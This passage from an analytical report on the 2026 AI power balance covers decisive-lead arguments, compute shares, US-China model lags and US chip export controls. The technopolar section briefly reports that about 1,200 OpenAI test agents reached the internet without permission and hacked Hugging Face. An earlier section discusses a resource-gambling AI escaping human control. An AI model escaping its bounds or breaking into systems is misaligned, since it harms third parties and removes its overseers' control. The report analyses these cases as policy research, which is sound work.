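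where $R_B$ is what the follower's own research adds each year and $\delta$ is how fast the leader's discoveries reach it. If the leader's research adds $R_A$ a year and both rates stay constant, the gap settles at $(R_A-R_B)/\delta$.

Suppose one unit is a year of progress at the old, unassisted pace. The leader adds 2 units a year, the follower's own research adds 1.6, and $\delta$ is 1. The gap settles at 0.4 units, which the leader covers in about ten weeks. If AI then makes both five times faster, the follower is still about ten weeks behind, but the gap is 2 units, or two years of progress at the old pace. The premise can therefore be true even if the measured lag in months never lengthens, so a test of it needs to examine what the leader's models can do that the follower's cannot.

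The follower's best hope is a high $\delta$. Knowledge spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs, distillation and theft. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) calls this a rubber-band dynamic, because open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months. Companies have good reason to slow this spread. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

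### Would a large lead be decisive?

Chan and colleagues argue that states can check one another only while no actor can vastly out-think the others. They suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, most plausibly in cyberspace, where it could use AI without waiting for factories to build equipment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a move from anarchy to hierarchy in international relations. That would be a bigger change than the one Waltz attributed to nuclear weapons.

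The war with Iran is a small test of how much power an AI advantage currently gives a state. Späth reports that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that in testing a Maven cell of 20 people matched the work of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. AI let the United States strike faster, but it did not stop Iran, a far weaker state, from knocking out Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with drones. Bostrom had in mind a much larger lead, so the war shows only that faster targeting falls well short of domination.

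Nuclear weapons make the requirement stricter. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to neutralise its submarines, mobile missiles and command systems almost simultaneously, with very little chance of failure. A brilliant plan would not be enough if the leader still had to build the sensors and interceptors it required. Chan and colleagues concede that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow even superhuman systems.

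In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off as a country runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. In their model, an adversary can also attack those inputs, which makes it harder for a leading country to keep growing. But the model is qualitative, and it leaves out the improvements in training efficiency that would drive a software explosion, so it cannot be used to judge whether such an explosion would outrun the physical limits.

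### Would the holder use it?

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, argues that it is implausible that several groups could hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Either the monopoly was a decisive advantage that the United States let lapse, or the early arsenal was too small to make four years as the only nuclear power decisive. Both readings weaken the single-winner argument, but only slightly, because they rest on one old case.

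Bostrom's answer to the precedent, as summarised in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, is that many of the restraints on people and governments would not apply to an artificial system. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and governments also have internal opponents and moral limits. An AI that valued every additional resource equally would accept any such gamble at slightly better than even odds. But this argument supports the third premise most strongly where a machine has escaped human control, and in that case no state has won.

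Fear could also lead a cautious government to act. A government that expects to lose its lead in AI within a year has a reason to use it now, and rivals who foresee this have a reason to sabotage it first.

### The technopolar argument

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that large technology companies had become geopolitical actors in their own right. They exercise something like sovereignty over digital space because they write its rules and decide who may enter. He used the term "technopolar" for an order in which such companies rival states.

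AI has strengthened part of this argument. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that companies have the ability to develop frontier models and most of the insight into their weaknesses. Governments depend on these companies even to learn what is happening. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the companies have supplied most of what the public knows about AI's risks, while the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Bremmer (2026) concludes in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* that almost nobody is governing AI. But a government that chooses not to regulate may still be able to, so clashes between governments and companies are better evidence of who holds power than a lack of regulation.

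In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The company refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, measures that could seriously harm its business. Anthropic sued. But the armed forces could not easily stop using Claude. According to Späth, it was part of the Maven system that helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours at the start of the war that same month.

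OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. A government that can choose between several good suppliers does not have to give in to any of them, but Washington would lose that choice if one company pulled far ahead. The growing-lead argument and the technopolar argument therefore support each other.

Anthropic obeyed the government's June order to end foreign access to its best models. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, listed in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), shows a slower kind of state power, because a court can impose damages or new obligations on a company only after the event. Chan and colleagues recount that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued over the hack in November, about four months after OpenAI disclosed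 it.

In these cases the American state could stop or punish a company but could not quickly do without it. A ministry in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi has much less power over the same companies, so the world may look technopolar from there. But the companies' power abroad lasts only as long as the American government allows it, as the June order showed. A company that defied a direct order from its home government and kept operating would be much better evidence for a technopolar world than anything that happened in 2026.

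### The diffusion argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most widely through its economy. He doubts that inventing the best technology makes a country powerful. Germany led the United States in much of chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy, by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. Japan later excelled in consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. Ding argues that spreading a technology takes decades and depends most on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt it.

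On Ding's theory, a few months' lead in models matters little, and several countries can gain at once. China's AI Plus policy, with its targets for everyday use, fits this theory better than the American talk of winning does. But AI may differ from Ding's cases in an important way, because it could do some of the engineering that adoption requires, while electric motors did not design better motors or retrain the workers who used them.

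Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They reject the belief that superintelligence will simply remove such bottlenecks, which they call technological determinism. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so no leader would have an exclusive advantage. They take the automation of AI research seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

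These critics reject different parts of the single-winner argument, so different observations would prove them wrong:

| Critic | What the critic denies | What would count against the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Ding | That the best models bring the most power (premise 2) | Over a decade or more, productivity grows fastest where models are best, even if fewer firms use them |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Mainly that capability overcomes slow institutions (premise 2), and also that a leader can keep it exclusive | The time from a new capability to its wide use shrinks sharply as models improve, or the best models stay out of others' reach for years |
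| Clancy and Naugle | That growth can continue past physical limits (premise 1) | Capability keeps accelerating after the supply of chips and electricity slows |

Ding's evidence would take the longest to arrive, and a government worried about the next two years can't wait for it. Slow institutions also support his argument less than they seem to. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI. The slowness that delays a new drug could also delay a parliament, regulator or alliance trying to restrain whoever is ahead.

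Diffusion matters least in cyber conflict, where a state could use a new model without first reorganising its factories or hospitals. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and Chan and colleagues think they could keep pace with attackers. The most useful early evidence would therefore be whether defenders using models several months old can still stop attacks that use the newest ones. If they can, a lead of a few months is unlikely to be decisive in any other area.

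## How many AI poles there are now, and what a world of several would look like

At the end of 2026, the United States has at least 70% of the world's AI compute, China has about 10%, and all other countries share the rest. That suggests two poles of very unequal size, but some other measures suggest only one.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest estimate of where AI chips are, relies mostly on customs records. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. But the importing and exporting countries' records don't always agree, so it can be unclear which of the two countries the chips are in. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server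 imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that China had 15 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and the United States had about three quarters. Its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the drop from 15 percent to the more recent 10 percent doesn't show that China lost ground. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives the same shares for China and the United States and puts the EU at under 5 percent.

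Estimating ownership takes more guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from the makers' revenue, and assigns them to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts the totals into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

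Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned about 11 percent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same database but measures the share in gigawatts. That probably overstates China's share of computing power, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Some of the remaining share, roughly 18 percent, belongs to other American companies, such as SpaceX, and some to owners the researchers could not name.

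The ownership database also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12 percent, or 17 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treated the question as open and used two methods, counting every chip China could have obtained and working out how many its companies need to train and serve their models.

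OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and the database credits it to the cloud companies that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks chip use separately for five leading developers. The difference between owning and using chips matters little for a count of countries as long as the cloud companies and their biggest tenants are all American.

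### From shares to a count

One can turn shares into a number of poles with a formula that economists use for market concentration. If $s_i$ is each country's share, the effective number of poles is

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Four equal countries give exactly 4. Unequal shares give less, because squaring makes the large ones count for more. With illustrative shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the squares add up to $0.49+0.04+0.01=0.54$, so $N$ is about 1.85. Current figures give:

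| What is counted | United States | China | Others | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8–1.9 |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71–89% | 11% | 0–18% | 1.2–1.9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 8 (South Korea only) | 2.2 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Not included | 1.1 |
| Models at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 | All | None | None | 1.0 |

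By location, $N$ is 1.78 if the other 18 percent belongs to a single country and 1.89 if it belongs to many tiny ones. By ownership, $N$ depends on how much of the hard-to-place 18 percent is American. It is 1.94 if none is and 1.24 if all is. If two thirds is American, which seems a reasonable middle guess, $N$ is about 1.4. Even the highest smuggling estimate would change that by less than 0.2.

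The ownership figure is probably lower because American companies own so many data centres abroad. An Amazon data centre in Bahrain counts for Bahrain by location and for the United States by ownership. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how common such splits are across 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four.

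Liu and Turobov warn that neither the ownership nor the location of the machines proves government control. Ownership is the better guide to peacetime power, as Washington's order of June 2026 showed. Location would matter more in a war because a host government could seize the machines.

The count of notable models looks the most multipolar because it gives a modest Korean model the same weight as the most capable model in the world. The AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models, almost the same ratio as in the table. Weighting the models by training compute removes most of this apparent multipolarity. Poleg charted the models in Epoch AI's database this way and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute.

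There can be more than one pole even when the effective number is below two, because the formula measures concentration, while being a pole depends on whether another state can dictate a country's choices. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, yet Chinese companies still train models that are only months behind the best. No other country has shown that it can withstand that kind of pressure.

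### Chips, money and people

China's weakest point is chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The 2028 figure is so low because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei by then and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which multiplies to a gap of about 99 times.

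Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The United States depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

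The investment figures in the table come from the AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026), and, like those for 2024, leave out government money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a gap that is harder to attribute to the omission of government money.

China is strongest in talent. It produced 41 percent of the top AI papers in the AI Index, and The Next Web reports that the flow of AI researchers to the United States has collapsed. That collapse will take years to shrink the existing American pool of researchers, so it matters more for the 2030s than for 2026. China also has more good laboratories. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. China loses little if one of them fails, but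 dividing scarce chips among so many makes it harder for any of them to reach the frontier.

### How far behind the others are

A lag in months can be measured backward, as the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now, or forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures are backward-looking, because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

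In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. These are some of the results, as the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | What it tests | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81 | 74 |
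| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench, private | Moving programs between languages | 78 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |

CAISI combined its results by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)})$. CAISI rescaled ability so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

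DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, which left less room for national bias, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out errors in its own setup.

The table also shows why newspapers can report that the gap has almost closed. The two models are three points apart on the mathematics test, where the leader scores 99 and has almost no room to pull further ahead, but 34 points apart on the private programming test. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent by October. Percentage gaps like these shrink as a test gets too easy for all the models, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test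 have been rising.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, came closer than DeepSeek had. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put it about a month and a half behind on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. The Epoch-based estimate roughly fits the scores scaling01 reports, about 155.5 for Kimi K3 and 160 for Anthropic's Fable 5, because Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises 14 points a year, which makes the gap about four months. CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model of that summer, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models on hacking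 tests.

The projected gap was longer. Extrapolating from past scores, scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after its April release.

#### Is the gap growing?

The gap between American and Chinese models has widened and narrowed without a clear long-term trend. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

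The gap between American and Chinese models has probably grown since the summer of 2026. On 8 December American models held all top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which is harder because it gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks for AI agents. But in little more than a month the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, and the new version is less likely to explain that.

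Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag American ones by up to nine months, which would be longer than average but well within the range since 2023. One strong Chinese release could also reverse a few months of widening. But scaling01 suspected in July that American companies were holding back their best models while the release rules were unclear. If so, the gap narrowed less over the summer than it appeared to.

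There is less evidence on Europe and the rest of the world. Epoch AI's series on the lag compares only the United States and China. No European, Korean or Japanese model was in the December top ten, where the lowest score was 51. Countries other than the United States and China also account for almost no frontier training compute, so their own models probably lag further behind than China's, though any figure in months would be a guess.

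### Three ways to arrange several powers

The number of powers does not determine what they allow their customers to do. Two equally large suppliers give an effective number of 2 whether they divide the world between them or compete for the same buyers.

Suppose the health ministry of a country with 40 million people wants AI to read chest X-rays and draft discharge letters in 300 public hospitals. The country has no chip industry and no frontier developer. The ministry could face two closed blocs, two suppliers that tolerate hedging, or several full hubs, meaning places with their own chips, cloud companies, models and capital. Its choices might look like this:

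| | Two closed blocs | Two suppliers, many hedging customers | Several full hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Those the bloc's leader licenses | Nvidia for most hospitals, Huawei for a backup site | The best offer from four or five makers |
| Cloud | A company from the leading country | One American and one Chinese provider | A regional provider, with another as backup |
| Model | The version the leader exports | An American model for hard cases and a stored Chinese open-weight model | One trained in a nearby hub, perhaps in the local language |
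| Safety rules | The bloc's certificate | The ministry's own tests, applied to both models | A choice of certificates, which the ministry must be able to judge |

Closed blocs would be the easiest for the ministry to run. It signs one contract, its engineers learn one system, and everyone knows which company to call when the software misses a tumour. But the ministry's effective number of suppliers is 1, whatever the number is for the world. If that supplier doubles its price or its government suspends exports, the ministry cannot switch to another, and X-rays pile up until human radiologists get to them.

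With two competing suppliers, the ministry can threaten to leave one for the other, but it needs two sets of contracts and tests, and staff who understand both systems. The backup's value depends on how the Chinese model compares with American ones in quality and price, which changed during 2026. Early in the year, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By December, Huxiu reported, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, while a much stronger OpenAI model cost $1.01. The ministry's threat to leave is weak if the backup is both worse and more expensive, though in an emergency it can still use an older model it has stored.

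Several full hubs would give the ministry the most choice. If four hubs had shares of 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent, the effective number of hubs would be 3.5. But each hub would have to recover the cost of training from fewer customers, so its models might be worse or more expensive. The ministry would also have to compare four or five sets of safety claims, which would be hard for a department with a handful of AI specialists. And if all the hubs bought processors from TSMC, a blockade of Taiwan would disrupt supplies to them all at once.

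The world today is closest to having two suppliers and customers who hedge between them, as Kazakhstan's membership of both camps shows. Washington's objection to "a competing vision" pushes the world towards closed blocs. The third arrangement does not exist yet.

### What a third pole would need

A third pole would need frontier models and compute that neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off. Clancy and Naugle propose a way to measure part of this, based on air power, where a country that flies imported jets depends on whoever designs the next generation. They would track what share of the compute a nation relies on is its own, and what share of the frontier models it uses in each generation it trained itself. A country with one small computer, one frontier model and no imports would score perfectly on both, so Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately, by total compute and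 the number of frontier models.

Every candidate falls short on scale. If the United States had 55 percent of the world's compute, China 15, a third power 25 and many small countries the rest, the effective number of poles would be about 2.6. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe will own about 5 percent in 2031, China 15 and other countries outside the United States 11, which leaves 69 percent for the United States. The effective number would then be 1.95 to 2, hardly different from today's. The forecast puts Europe at 21 gigawatts, which implies about 420 worldwide, more than 13 times what all American data centres used in 2025. That total may well be too high, but Europe's share would stay small even if everyone built less.

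According to the same forecast, almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects are planned in the rest of the world, more than Europe's whole projected capacity. These projects do not form a pole, because they belong to different states and, in the Gulf at least, depend on American chips and operators. South Korea has a strong position in memory and better models than most countries, but it is small and relies on American protection.

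The EU is the closest candidate for another pole. It has a chokepoint in ASML, a model developer in Mistral, and a common market and trade policy. A coalition with Japan and South Korea, of the kind Brookings proposes, would have more of the AI stack, but its members would not yet be bound tightly enough to act as one pole. Scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has so far shown no serious interest in doing so.

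Europe may have good reason to hold back. Späth argues that there are two contests. In one, the United States and China compete for the frontier, and in the other, everybody else tries to manage dependence well. He thinks most states make the mistake of entering the first. His advice to stay out of it holds as long as models good enough for hospitals and factories remain easy to get from abroad. If they stopped being available, Europe would first need its own model about as close to the frontier as China's are now, and then enough chips to keep it running without American licences.

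## Whether a bloc can control who gets computing power

Almost every country that wants a large AI data centre needs chips that the US government can refuse to license for export. It has used this power mainly against China, which has far fewer chips than its companies want but still trains models close to the frontier. The United States has more control over countries like Malaysia, which have no advanced chipmakers of their own and little to retaliate with.

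### How chip controls work

Chip controls start with a performance threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes American export rules, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP}=\text{trillions of operations per second}\times\text{bits per operation}.$$

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is $989\times16=15{,}824$. Multiplying by the number of bits makes chips that work quickly on short numbers comparable to chips that work on longer ones.

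Above the threshold, an exporter may need a licence, depending on where the chip is going, who will own it and what it is for. BIS considers some applications case by case and usually refuses others under a "presumption of denial". It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods, software and technology.

The controls also cover many goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan falls under American law if the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment, as every advanced factory does. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that, under this rule, foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, need a BIS licence to supply certain listed firms. In May 2025 BIS warned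 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of these rules.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples was SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 Western governments had it disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman added that a state needs laws and agencies able to exploit the hub. The United States has both for chips, which helps explain why it gets more leverage from Dutch lithography machines than the Netherlands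 does.

### From one rival to the whole world, and back

Groups of governments used to set most export controls together, and CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says they never treated the controls as bargaining tools. In October 2022 the Biden administration acted alone in restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. One aim, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, was to cut off China's access to the future of AI.

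The first version was easy to design around. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the H800, which was otherwise nearly the same as the H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A year later BIS dropped the condition about links in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of only 2,368 but faster memory than the H100. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20's TPP understated its usefulness.

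According to the law firm King & Spalding, BIS had issued four rounds of chip rules by January 2025. It then tried to extend its controls worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 18 allies and partners could receive chips under a licence exception, and other countries could receive limited amounts unless they were under an arms embargo. The main cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, but companies with pre-approved data centres could exceed it.

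The rule also covered the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from allies in the middle tier. The caps would have given Washington more control over friendly countries than over China, which was already under stricter rules, and those countries could complain to an administration that wanted their business.

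Controls on China loosened too. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, in July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. The H200, which Trump approved in December for a 25 percent share, is nearly seven times as powerful by TPP. BIS set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters had to:

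- show that the sales would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers
- ship no more of a product to China than half of what they had shipped for use in the United States
- have an independent American laboratory test the chips
- list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran

The last condition is a small panopticon. In return for a licence, Washington learns who is using the computing power.

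The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that selling chips to China while worrying about Chinese access to chips abroad sent "mixed signals". Three days before the H200 rule took effect, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled chips over the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

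### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip could still legally rent one in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It acted without waiting for Congress by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the rental.

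Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and also when its operator takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that American chips remain covered inside foreign-made servers, even when they make up a small part of the server's value. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

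"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which for the H100 is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824}\approx758.3,$$

so a data centre can provide 758 of them without a licence but not 759. The number depends on the chip:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 | Case by case |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 | Case by case |
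| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 | Presumption of denial |

The threshold allows a lot of other work but rules out frontier training. DeepSeek reported that the V3 training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 758 H100s could provide in about five months. Epoch AI estimates that the 2025 American model Grok 4 took $5\times10^{26}$ operations to train, which would take the same 758 chips about 53 years at 40 percent of peak speed.

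A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole, and a large training run generally needs such links. Running a finished model doesn't need them, because each site can serve its own users. The rule should therefore hinder training more than everyday use, although BIS wants to limit both.

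The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, is less convincing. A Chinese video company can keep renting large numbers of chips for this purpose, and the same chips can train language models. ISIS Malaysia found that data-centre operators cannot verify what their tenants run, which suggests that inspectors will struggle to tell the two uses apart.

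The second main part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore expand in Johor more easily than the Malaysian company YTL can, although Microsoft still needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with computing power above the threshold. The exemption shifts ownership of computing power in the five countries towards American companies, even if no chips are diverted.

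Singapore signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology one day before BIS announced the rule, but signing did not exempt it. BIS may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions. Five governments are therefore responsible for enforcing an American policy towards China that they did not choose.

### Licences for the Gulf

American licences have given Washington influence over the Gulf's AI plans since before the Diffusion Rule. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and cut its Chinese ties to work with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirates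 also promised large investments in the United States.

Data centres can also apply for approval in advance under a programme that BIS extended to them in October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that an operator that meets high standards of physical security and cybersecurity can receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences.

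Washington's influence comes mostly from its control over future shipments, because a Gulf company that wants to run the best AI must replace its chips every few years and needs a licence each time. The November 2026 rule restored the formal licence requirement for the Gulf states and, through the threshold, lets Washington influence which customers a Gulf data centre accepts. The companies have agreed to these terms because Chinese chipmakers cannot supply nearly as many comparable chips. If Huawei could, Washington would find it much harder to impose the conditions.

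### How much computing power gets through

China gets advanced computing power in four ways, and American controls limit some of them much more than others:

| Route | Evidence of size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchases | $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter of 2026 | Both governments' approval |
| Smuggling | About 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (Epoch AI) | Enforcement |
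| Renting abroad | No reliable total | The November 2026 rule |
| Chinese production | Huawei: under 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Equipment and memory |

#### Licensed sales

Beijing has restricted licensed chip purchases at least as much as Washington has. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but Beijing was approving imports case by case, and most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

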